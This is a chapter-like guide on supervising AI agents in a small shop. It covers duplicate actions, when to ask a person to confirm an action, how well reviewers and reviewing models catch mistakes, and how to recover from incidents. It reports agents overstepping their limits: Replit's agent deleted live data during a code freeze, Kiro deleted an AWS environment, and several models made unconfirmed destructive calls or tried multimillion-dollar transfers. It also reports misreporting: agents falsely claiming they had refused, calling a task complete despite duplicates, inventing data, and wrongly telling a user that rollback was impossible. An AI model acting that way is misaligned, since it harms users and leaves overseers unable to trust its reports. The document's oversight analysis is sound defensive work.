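Many services don't accept idempotency keys. With these services, the harness can only check for the effect and retry if it is missing, which duplicates the effect if the original request arrives after the check. Suppose the harness sends Bob a payment, gets no reply, finds no payment after five minutes and sends it again. If the network delayed the original request by ten minutes, Bob gets both payments.

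Li proves that no cleverer way of checking can solve this. Imagine two situations that begin with the same timeout. In one, the request is lost for good. In the other, it will take effect after a delay d. An agent that always completes the task must, when the request is lost, send it again within some time T. Let v be the time a completed payment takes to show up in the bank's records. If

d > T + v

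then every check the agent makes before resending gives the same answer in both situations. It will therefore resend in both, and where the request was merely late, Bob gets paid twice. A better model can't escape this, because the information it needs doesn't exist yet.

In the tests, six leading models made duplicates in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way, compared with 0.5% when only the reply was missing. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 25%, and Claude Opus 5.5 made duplicates in 68%. When the network delivered one request twice, the leading models had duplicates in 74% of runs. In that case the agent sees a normal success message and has no reason to check, so only a key sent with the original request helps.

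Waiting before checking whether an action took effect works if the service guarantees a maximum delay, but few services publish one. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds and the harness waited 120 seconds before checking, 99% of runs were entirely correct. When the delay varied unpredictably between 40 seconds and two hours and the harness waited up to an hour, 84% of runs were correct, and the average task took 50 minutes. With idempotency keys, 94% were correct, and tasks took a minute and a half.

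Letting agents check whether a request took effect can even increase duplicates. Li found duplicates in 28 to 31% of runs when agents could look up the effect of a request without a key, but in only 13% when they could not. The leading models asked a person in 87% of cases when they had no lookup, but relied on an out-of-date answer when they had one. Adding a safety layer had a similar effect on GPT-6 Sol. After a message that the layer would verify each request before repeating it, the model asked for help less often and made more duplicates when requests were late.

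The person in those tests always knew the truth, but a real employee might not. If a payment service offers neither a key nor a way to look up past payments, the employee can't see what happened either. She might call the bank or wait for the monthly statement. Asking Bob is less reliable, since he would gain from a second payment.

If nobody can find out, the operator has to choose which mistake to risk. Let q be the probability that the original request took effect or still will, D the cost of a duplicate and M the cost of leaving the action undone. Resending is the better choice when

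q × D < (1 − q) × M

Suppose Bob would keep a second $500, and a missed payment would incur a $20 late fee. Resending then makes sense only if q is below 20/520, or about 4%. A timeout alone rarely justifies that much confidence, so the harness should stop and leave the payment to a person. The harness can resend an email telling a customer that her parcel is on its way, because a duplicate does almost no harm and a missing message may lead to a phone call.

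The shop should make this choice for each tool in advance and write it into the harness, because the agent will often fail to recognize that there is a choice to make. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where Li found a duplicate, so an employee who relied on those reports would have had no reason to look further. A short program that compares each day's refunds in the payment company's records with those in the effect log would find the extra ones by the next morning.

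## Deciding which actions a person must confirm

If the shop can neither reverse an action nor trust the agent to get it right, the harness can stop and ask an employee. A *confirmation* is a person's approval of one specific action before the harness executes it. Reviewing each request takes the employee's time, and she may approve a mistake anyway, so the shop needs a rule for when to ask.

### Weighing a question against its cost

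Let p be the probability that the proposed action is wrong, L the loss that nobody could recover if it went ahead, d the probability that the reviewer would notice the mistake, and c the cost of asking. If the harness doesn't ask, the average loss per action is p × L. If it does, the shop pays c every time and still loses L whenever the action is wrong and the reviewer misses it, for an average of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is cheaper when

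p × L × d > c

Suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier $200,000. The chance that the payment is wrong is 0.1%, and a reviewer would notice 60% of wrong payments. Asking a person to confirm prevents an average loss of 0.001 × $200,000 × 0.6 = $120. If the review takes five minutes of an employee's time, worth $3, the harness should ask. Now suppose the agent wants to make an edit that the shop can restore, and a mistake would cost at most $50 to fix. At the same rates, asking prevents an average loss of at most 3 cents, so a $3 review would cost at least a hundred times what it saved.

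L includes only what stays lost after recovery. A good backup in a separate account lowers L for every action it covers, so a person has to confirm fewer actions.

The formula leaves out the harm of refusing a correct action, and it compares only two options. *CASEL* (2026) gives a broader version with six options, including checking a fact first, trying the action in an isolated copy and not acting at all. For each option, it multiplies the remaining chance of error by the severity of the consequence, then adds penalties for computation and for interrupting someone. It selects the option with the lowest total.

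The detection rate d depends partly on how many other requests the reviewer gets. Suppose too many prompts cut it from 60% to 10%. Reviewing the $200,000 payment then prevents an average loss of $20 instead of $120. That is still more than $3, so the harness should still require confirmation, but the average loss the reviewer misses has risen from $80 to $180. If the agent saves only a few dollars of work on each payment, the company would do better to have an employee make large payments herself.

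Unnecessary questions therefore take up the reviewer's time and also weaken the review of other actions. If 200 requests a day about restorable edits wore the reviewer down, they would prevent at most $1 of losses a day at the 10% rate, while reducing the protection on a single large payment by $100.

### How many requests a rule produces

Requiring confirmation only for actions that are hard to undo may not reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi compared two rules on recordings of 1,209 runs of simulated office and customer-service tasks in which nobody was attacking the agent. A rule that required confirmation before every write would have produced 1,895 requests. Their rule, which requires it for anything from class R2 upwards and for possible leaks, would have produced 1,904. The two rules would have produced the same number of requests in 1,196 of the runs, because nearly everything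 the agents changed was at least R2.

A cruder rule that required confirmation only for high-severity actions would have produced 1,087 requests, but it would have paused only 9 of the 29 successful attacks that the reversibility rule paused in full. No real person answered these requests, so the replay measures the number of interruptions, not how people would have responded.

Reversibility classes don't reduce confirmation prompts much because they don't account for the size of the loss. A harness that uses the decision rule will require confirmation for a $5,000 refund but not for a $5 one.

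Irreversible actions seem to be rare in most uses of agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 998,481 tool calls made by the company's business customers. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These estimates are rough because Anthropic couldn't see its customers' whole systems. Nearly half of the calls were also for software engineering. At 0.8%, the shop's 500 calls a day would include four irreversible ones, but a support agent that emails customers all day will make many more.

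### How often people catch an agent's mistakes

Users of Claude Code approve almost everything it asks to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because if only one command in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them. Measuring attention requires planting mistakes and counting how many people notice them.

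In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing these prompts with its own automatic reviewer. Even so, a person who reviews dozens of prompts in a session could plausibly catch 10% of the dangerous commands.

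People did much better in an experiment with fewer prompts and everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the seven. A model that reviewed each action blocked about 54%.

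A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The options for each were "allow", "ask" or "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. Of the 148 that went through, people had approved 133 when asked. Fewer prompts don't guarantee better attention, although the three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the reason.

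A reviewer may also look carefully and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed short tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. In 71 cases, the code passed the supplied checks but broke one of the written requirements. The programmers fixed 28 of these faults (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

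An obvious failure seemed to make them more alert, but not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second group is very small, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

Showing people more of the agent's work may not help either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant, ordering a pizza and side dishes, believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two. In a later study, also with twelve people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more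 confident that the agent was right.

Outside the laboratory, many people stop reviewing altogether. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to run without asking permission.

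Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, according to Anthropic. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which suggests that many watch the work as it happens. Watching and interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise code changes that users can revert, but it doesn't work for an email, which has already been sent by the time they interrupt.

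### Whether models stop to ask

An agent could spare people most of these prompts if it reliably asked only when it should. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more systematically with 17 models and 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task differs in one detail, such as a missing account number or two records that contradict each other, and the agent should refuse or ask a question. A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

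The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted, but held back in only 59.1% of those where they shouldn't have. They were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that only asked for information, but this difference is too small to be meaningful.

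Seven of the 17 models tested cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the model should have held back, it took the action and then told the user that it had refused. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low. All 17 models are older than the current flagships, which may do better. But within the model families tested, newer versions that completed more tasks were not consistently better at holding back.

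Small models, which companies can run cheaply on their own machines, can also skip confirmation they were told to get. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) gave an office assistant's tools to a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They told it to get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. In 498 tasks, it made 94 destructive tool calls without confirmation. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending an email.

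Training on correct examples eliminated these violations when the tools stayed the same. Kovalenko and Redchych then gave the models online-shopping tools that were absent from training. In 547 tasks, the untrained model made 7 unconfirmed payments, cancellations or refunds. Five versions trained on different sets of examples each made between 19 and 64. The trained models had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools, not before irreversible actions in general. An operator who adds a tool can't assume that the model will ask before using it.

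The harness should therefore decide when to ask a person for confirmation. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared written instructions with a check that runs outside the agent's model, using seven models and 144 simulated scenarios. The instructions made some models refuse nearly everything. GPT-4o carried out 79% of properly authorised actions without the instructions and 4% with them. With the outside check, the seven systems blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions and carried out 75 to 92% of authorised ones. There were only 24 authorised scenarios, so the second range is rough.

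A model's own questions still help resolve unclear requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An operator should welcome these questions but not rely on them to stop a payment.

### What a request has to show

A reviewer can't catch a mistake that the request doesn't show. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a single line with the raw command. That line may not show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the file contains.

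At 15:00, one request for the whole group, like the list from a dry run, would have given an employee a much better chance of noticing the mistake than 400 separate commands:

| What the reviewer needs | Poor request | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| The exact target | `delete_customer(id=4117)` | Names of the customers, with the date of each one's last order |
| The number of items | 400 separate prompts | "400 customers, 371 of whom have ordered in the past year" |
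| What nobody can undo | "This action may be destructive" | "400 emails will go out, and we can't recall them" |
| The age of the last good copy | Nothing | "Last backup: 02:00 today, 13 hours ago. 260 orders since then" |

The harness should take these facts from the database and the backup system. If the agent writes the summary, it will repeat its mistake and describe the 400 customers as test accounts. Similarly, Anthropic hides an agent's messages from its automatic reviewer so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action.

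The backup's age is useful only if the backup works, so the harness should go by the last copy that passed a restore test. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from the action.

Grouping related actions may help people take a request seriously. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of this gap must exist because plans are easier to disagree with, since a user can reject a harmless plan if she prefers another approach.

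Asking partway through a long task can also save work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when to interrupt an agent to minimize the total time spent checking and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, checking at those points cut the time per task by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 people preferred it. The shop's agent could show an employee its list of supposed test accounts before it drafts any emails. The employee might correct the list in a minute, but the harness should still require confirmation before the deletions.

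### Choosing a form of confirmation

Clicking "approve" takes the least effort of any form of confirmation and is the easiest to do without thinking. The shop could require stronger confirmation for actions that risk larger losses, or replace the person for actions that risk smaller ones.

| Form | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One person approves | A view from someone who may know what the request meant | Attention falls as prompts multiply |
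| One person types a detail, such as "400" | She has to look at that detail | She may copy it without thinking |
| Two people approve | A second chance to notice | Each may rely on the other |
| A spending budget | A limit on the total loss, however often the agent is wrong | No protection against leaks or deletions |
| A second model reviews | A cheap check that doesn't get tired | It may misjudge what the user agreed to |

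Typed confirmation works best when the reviewer has to type the fact most likely to expose a mistake. An employee who expects to remove about ten test accounts may stop when she has to type "400", the number of accounts the agent is about to remove. The confirmation request should go to a device or account the agent can't control, because an agent that operates her browser could type the number itself.

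Two reviewers who each notice 60% of mistakes together notice up to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. For the $200,000 payment, adding the second reviewer costs another $3 and prevents a further $48 of loss on average. For payments below about $12,500, a second reviewer costs more than she saves. These figures assume that the two judge independently. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved the payment may barely check it, so the harness should hide the first answer until both have decided.

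**A spending budget** limits the loss from a mistake the agent repeats. Suppose a shop lets the agent issue refunds of up to $20 without confirmation. If the agent misreads a policy and refunds 400 customers $20 each, the shop loses $8,000 before anyone reviews a refund. With a daily budget of $300, the harness stops after 15 of these refunds and requires a person to confirm any more. The harness or the payment company has to enforce the budget, because the model could fail to follow a budget instruction in the same conversation where it misreads the refund policy.

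**Review by a second model** has been standard in Claude Code for most individual users and small teams since August 2026. In this "auto mode", ordinary rules let harmless actions through, and a language model reviews the rest. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

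Anthropic tested an early version of the reviewer on 52 overreaching actions from its employees' real sessions. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, which would mean two a day at the shop. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite shared history.

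In the later experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people had been shown. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The decision rule supports that advice. If a second model caught 83% of wrong $200,000 payments, the average loss per payment would fall from $200 to $34. A person who caught 60% of the remaining errors would prevent another $20 of loss on average, well above the $3 cost of her time. She may also be good at catching errors the model misses, because she knows what she agreed to. For a $500 payment, her review would prevent only about 5 cents of further loss, so the second model is enough.

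A second model can make the same mistakes as the first, and it can review an action using only the information it receives. A reviewer that doesn't receive the results of tool calls couldn't have detected that the 400 customers had recent orders. It might still have blocked the deletions, because under Anthropic's rules a vague request such as "clean up old branches" isn't sufficient permission for a mass deletion.

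### The shop's six tools

Suppose the shop has tested every tool on 600 different requests without an error, so p could be as high as 0.5%. It assumes that a reviewer who gets only a few requests a day notices 60% of mistakes. Asking prevents an average loss of 0.005 × 0.6 × L, or 0.3% of the unrecoverable loss L. If a well-designed request takes half a minute to check, at a cost of 30 cents, the harness should ask whenever L is above $100.

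| Action | Loss nobody can recover | Loss prevented by asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_customer` | $0 | $0 | Don't ask |
| `edit_note`, with the old text saved | $6 of staff time | 2 cents | Don't ask |
| `issue_refund`, $20 | $20 | 6 cents | Don't ask within the daily budget |
| `issue_refund`, $500 | $500 | $1.50 | Ask |
| `send_email`, standard text to the address on record | $10 | 3 cents | Don't ask |
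| `send_email`, anything else to an outsider | $5,000 if it leaks personal data | $15 | Ask |
| `delete_customer`, archive mode | $6 of staff time | 2 cents | Don't ask |
| `delete_customer`, permanent | $200 | 60 cents | Ask |
| `replace_access_key`, old key still works | $6 of staff time | 2 cents | Don't ask |
| `replace_access_key`, old key stops working | $600 for 15 missed orders | $1.80 | Ask |

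The losses are guesses, but some of the decisions would stay the same even if the guesses were poor. The loss from a leak would have to be fifty times smaller before the harness could skip asking for confirmation. The estimate for permanent deletion is only twice the threshold, so the shop should check it more closely. The shop could also give the agent only the archive mode, so that there are no permanent deletions to confirm.

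The harness should add up similar actions before it applies the threshold. Archiving one customer puts $6 at stake and sending one standard email puts $10 at stake, so neither justifies a confirmation request on its own. For 400 of each, the total is $6,400, and asking for confirmation prevents an average loss of $19.20. Under this rule, an employee would have received one request at 15:00 covering all 800 calls.

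If the reviewer's detection rate fell to 10%, the threshold would rise from $100 to $600. Under the formula, the harness would stop asking about $500 refunds and permanent deletions, although these would be as dangerous as before. At such a low detection rate, the shop should fix the reviews or take the tools away from the agent, rather than let it act without confirmation.

The shop can measure the detection rate by occasionally sending employees a request that it knows to be wrong, as in Anthropic's experiment. The harness must be set never to carry out these requests, even if an employee approves them. If employees catch 12 out of 20, the assumed 60% is reasonable. Employees should know about these tests, which may also give them a reason to keep reading the requests.

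### Legal requirements and official guidance

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to confirm every action an agent takes.

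The article comes closest to requiring confirmation for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An operator of a high-risk system therefore needs to check the current date for its category. An agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds would not normally be high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to the shop.

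*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains more specific guidance on agents, although it has no legal force. It recommends that developers build controls to pause, redirect and stop an agent, and that these controls operate outside the agent's reasoning so that the agent can't tamper with them. Businesses that use agents should decide in advance what will trigger an intervention, based on how much risk they can accept. Whoever controls the environment where the agent runs is responsible for stopping it and, where necessary, reversing its effects.

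## Responding when an irreversible error has happened

After an irreversible error, it is safer to begin with steps that lose nothing. An employee who finds 400 customers missing will be tempted to load last night's backup at once, but doing so would erase 260 orders. Anything that overwrites data or sends messages can wait until the staff know what happened.

### The order of the steps

1. **Stop the agent and revoke its credentials.** An agent can follow one wrong decision with further actions that make matters worse, as the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). The employee should shut down the harness, because a message telling the agent to stop may not work. Revoking the credentials covers cases where the agent has started another program, or where monitoring software restarts the harness. She should also pause any outgoing mail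 that is still waiting.

2. **Preserve the logs and the damaged state.** The damaged database holds every legitimate change since the last backup, and the logs are the best list of what the agent did. An engineer takes a snapshot of the database and copies the harness's log, the agent's conversation and the mail log to storage the agent can't reach. She also suspends the automatic deletion of old backups, which could otherwise remove the last good copy during the investigation.

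3. **Find out from the systems what can be recovered.** She opens the backup account, notes the time of the newest copy, and looks for snapshots and database logs. She also asks the provider, since both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS got their data back from copies they couldn't see themselves.

4. **Restore into a separate place.** On a spare machine, she can check that the copy is complete before anything depends on it. If she has picked the wrong copy, she loses only time.

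5. **Merge later legitimate work.** She moves only the missing or damaged data back into the live system. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a whole file erased a colleague's later edits every time. If a record has changed on both sides, a person has to decide which version to keep.

6. **Compare the result with outside records.** The payment company, the mail provider and the customers have evidence of what left the system. A restored database can look perfectly consistent and still lack an order that somebody has paid for.

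7. **Notify and compensate.** This usually comes last because a message sent too early may also be wrong, and the shop would then have to correct its correction. If the harm is still growing, for example because a parcel is on its way to the wrong address, someone should pick up the phone immediately. Where personal data is involved, the law may set its own deadline for reporting.

Preserving the damaged state is worthwhile even when the checkout is down. At 20 orders an hour, the shop loses about three orders during the ten minutes it takes to make a snapshot, which protects 260.

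### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin recovered a deleted database in July 2025 after an agent told him recovery was impossible. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business-software companies. He was building an app for SaaStr on Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language requests. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

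The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows, by date, the posts Lemkin made while working on the project. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. A day later he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with made-up data and reports.

Lemkin had also declared a *code freeze*, a period in which nobody may change the software. Replit had no setting that enforced one, so the freeze existed only as instructions in the conversation. In his account, SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, Lemkin counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

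During the freeze, some database queries came back empty, and the agent responded by running commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles from the live data. Lemkin had not realised that the app used a single database for both development and live data. The agent's commands would have been just as destructive in an established business, though The Stack questions whether "production" is the right word for a quickly built test project.

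The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. On 19 July he posted that Replit's rollback function had worked, although Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. According to SaaStr, however, the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation on backups. Lemkin calls the false statement a lie, but it could also be what a model produces when asked about something it has no information on. The published accounts don't establish which it was. Lemkin told Fortune he would now challenge such a statement.

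Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data* (2025). Within 72 hours he had announced several changes:

| Problem | Replit's change | What the change left open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could alter live data during development | Separate databases for development and live use | Damage to the development database |
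| The agent gave false information about recovery | Access to Replit's documentation, and a restore with one click | The agent could still be wrong |
| Users couldn't discuss plans without risking changes | A mode for planning only | A freeze that binds the agent while it is building |

Separating the databases was the most valuable change because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a freeze in such apps, and seconds later the agent violated another one.

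Replit has since changed rollbacks so that they leave the database alone by default, according to *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* in its current documentation. Users can tick a box to include the development database, but they have to restore the live database separately, to a chosen moment. Someone who remembered Lemkin's success and only clicked "rollback" would get old code running on damaged live data.

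A user who has rolled back too far can roll forward again, but making new changes puts the later checkpoints on a separate branch of the history. The agent should therefore stay off until someone has checked the result of the rollback. It has more limited access to live data than it did in 2025, because it now reads that data through a read-only copy, as Replit's *Development and production* describes.

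### Why an apology is not evidence

Lemkin's agent misjudged the backups. When he questioned it, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and destroyed months of work. Asked to score how severe its actions were, it answered 95 out of 100, as Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports.

Lemkin could rely on the agent's confession only where he already had better evidence. He could see from the database that the agent had deleted the records. It had not destroyed every version, since the rollback worked. The phrase "months of work" is hard to reconcile with a project that was about nine days old. No log could confirm or refute that the agent had panicked.

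Breunig (2026) writes in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even if it made a good choice. He suggests testing this by pretending to be angry after a model has done good work. Because the model apologises whether or not it did wrong, its apology is almost no evidence of an error.

Suppose the shop's staff think it equally likely that the agent or a colleague deleted a record. If the agent would apologise 95% of the time when it was responsible and 90% of the time when it wasn't, an apology raises the probability that it was responsible to

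0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The staff started at 50%, so they have learned almost nothing. The harness's log would settle the question in a minute.

Asking the agent is still a useful way to find leads. Breunig says the question often turns up a stray piece of text from hundreds of lines earlier that influenced the model. If the shop's agent points to a sentence in an employee's message, an engineer can check whether that sentence was in the model's input before the deletion. She can then run the same request several times on a test copy, with and without the sentence. If the deletions occur only when the sentence is there, she has good evidence of the cause.

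| What the staff need to know | Where to look |
|---|---|
| What the agent changed | The harness's log, and a comparison of the backup with the damaged database |
| Whether the data can be recovered | The backup account and the provider |
| Which emails went out | The mail provider's delivery log |
| What led to the calls | The model's input just before them, and repeated runs on a test copy |

Data an agent leaves behind can be as unreliable as its explanations. Lemkin also found that Replit's agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people, according to The Register. Counting the rows would not have exposed them, so anyone checking a recovered database should look up a sample of its customers in the payment company's records.

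### Thirteen hours at Amazon

Recovering all the data can't give customers back the time they spent without a service. In mid-December 2025, a system that Amazon Web Services customers use to examine their cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*) that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. The agent determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

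Engineers sometimes rebuild a system instead of repairing it because a fresh copy can be easier to get right. This is reasonable if the rebuild takes five minutes or customers can use another copy in the meantime. An agent that evaluates only the final state may not account for hours when customers can't use the system.

Amazon rejected the report's account of the cause. It blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the event was brief and affected AWS Cost Explorer, a cost management service, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. A spokesperson also confirmed to Reuters that the event had interrupted only that service.

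Amazon's account and the Financial Times's differ more on blame than on what happened. Amazon told the newspaper it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved, so it did not deny their involvement. The engineer had broader permissions than expected and did not need a second person's approval. Those permissions made the deletion possible, and according to the newspaper, the agent then chose to delete. Amazon's reply doesn't address that choice, and the newspaper's unnamed sources are the only evidence of it.

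Amazon employees also described an earlier disruption involving another of the company's AI tools. Amazon told the newspaper that this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". After the December event, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This was sensible, since a reviewer could have questioned the deletion regardless of who or what proposed it.

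Neither account mentions lost data. But a customer who needed to look into an unexpected bill during those 13 hours could not, and restoring the service didn't change that. The interruption alone would reduce a service's availability for the year to about 99.85%.

A 13-hour closure would lose the shop about 260 orders, the same number that a hasty restore at 15:00 would erase. An engineer could copy the erased orders back from the snapshot of the damaged database, but the shop has no record of who would have ordered during a closure.

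### The shop after 15:00

Suppose the shop has only its nightly backup, with no archive mode and no delay on outgoing mail. At 15:10 one of the 400 customers whose records were deleted phones to ask why her account is closed.

An employee shuts down the harness and revokes the credentials its tools use. The checkout uses a different login, so it keeps taking orders. She puts a notice on the login page saying that some accounts are temporarily unavailable and that customers needn't do anything. She can change the notice at any time, unlike a sent email.

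By 15:25 an engineer has saved the damaged database and the logs. She finds the 02:00 backup and loads it onto a spare machine, which takes 20 minutes. She compares the two databases and finds that exactly 400 customers are missing from the live one, and their customer numbers match the deletions in the harness's log. If more had been missing, she would have had to look for another cause. She copies the 400 records into the live database and leaves everything else alone.

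Ten of these records had changed between 02:00 and 15:00, so the restored versions are out of date:

- Six customers had entered new addresses, which the engineer finds on the orders they placed that day.
- Three records had notes that the agent had edited. The harness's log contains the new text because it was part of the tool calls.
- One record had a long note that an employee typed at 10:00. No copy exists, so he writes down what he remembers.

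Three other customers opened new accounts after reading the email, so each now has two. An employee merges each pair by hand, keeping the order history from the old account and the password from the new one.

At 16:00 the engineer compares the shop's orders with the payment company's records. The shop has 280 orders since 02:00, but the payment company lists 281 payments. One customer was paying when the agent deleted her record, and her order failed after the payment went through. Nothing in the database would have revealed this. An employee calls her and enters the order again.

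The mail provider's log shows that all 400 emails arrived. At 16:15, with every account working, the shop writes to the same addresses. It explains that it closed the accounts by mistake and that they are open again with their order history, and it asks anyone who lost money because of the error to reply. If it had sent this message at 15:15, customers would have tried to log in and failed.

| What the error affected | Outcome |
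|---|---|
| 400 customer records | Restored from the 02:00 backup |
| 260 orders placed before 15:00 | Kept, because nobody replaced the live database |
| Nine later changes to customer records | Merged from orders and the harness's log |
| Three duplicate accounts | Merged by hand |
| One payment without an order | Found in the payment company's records and corrected |
| 400 "account closed" emails | Corrected by a new message |
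| One employee's note | Lost, apart from what he remembers |
| Orders from customers who went elsewhere | Lost, number unknown |
| About an hour of two people's time | Lost |

One customer replies that she had meant to leave anyway and would like her account to stay closed. The shop should close it again at her request. Matching the old database exactly would be the wrong goal here, because the error and the correction have already changed what some customers want.

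The agent can go back to work once the shop has fixed the tool that let it delete customers outright. It should start with a new conversation that doesn't contain the mistake about test accounts, but the harness has to keep its effect log.

### When a false record has misled later decisions

Within an hour, the shop could list all 400 people affected by the deletion. There may be no such list when an agent has relied on a false record for weeks.

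Suppose the shop lets its agent keep notes for use in later conversations. On 1 October the agent misreads one customer's case and saves the note "Lamps from the summer sale can't be returned". It refuses refunds for those lamps until 12 November, when an employee finds the note and deletes it. But deleting the note doesn't identify the customers the agent turned away.

To find the refused refunds, the shop needs a record of every request, including those that ended without any change. Searching the tool calls won't help much, because when the agent refused a refund, it only wrote a polite reply and made no `issue_refund` call.

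The false note may also have led to other false notes. If the agent summarised its notes in late October, it may now have a summary that reads "Sale items are final", which also affects people who bought chairs. Deleting the original note leaves the summary in place.

Even deleting every copy of a wrong memory may not correct a decision the agent has already made. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to name a new button on a web page. Its memory held the wrong label, "Add to Private Task", in three places: the raw evidence, an observation drawn from it, and a short stored answer. One repair method deleted all three, but the agent still produced the wrong label. Another method reran the recorded steps and recovered the right label, "Attach to Private Task", but did not fully account for the cleanup of all three memories. This is a single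 illustrative case, and a wrong label is much easier to correct than a refused refund.

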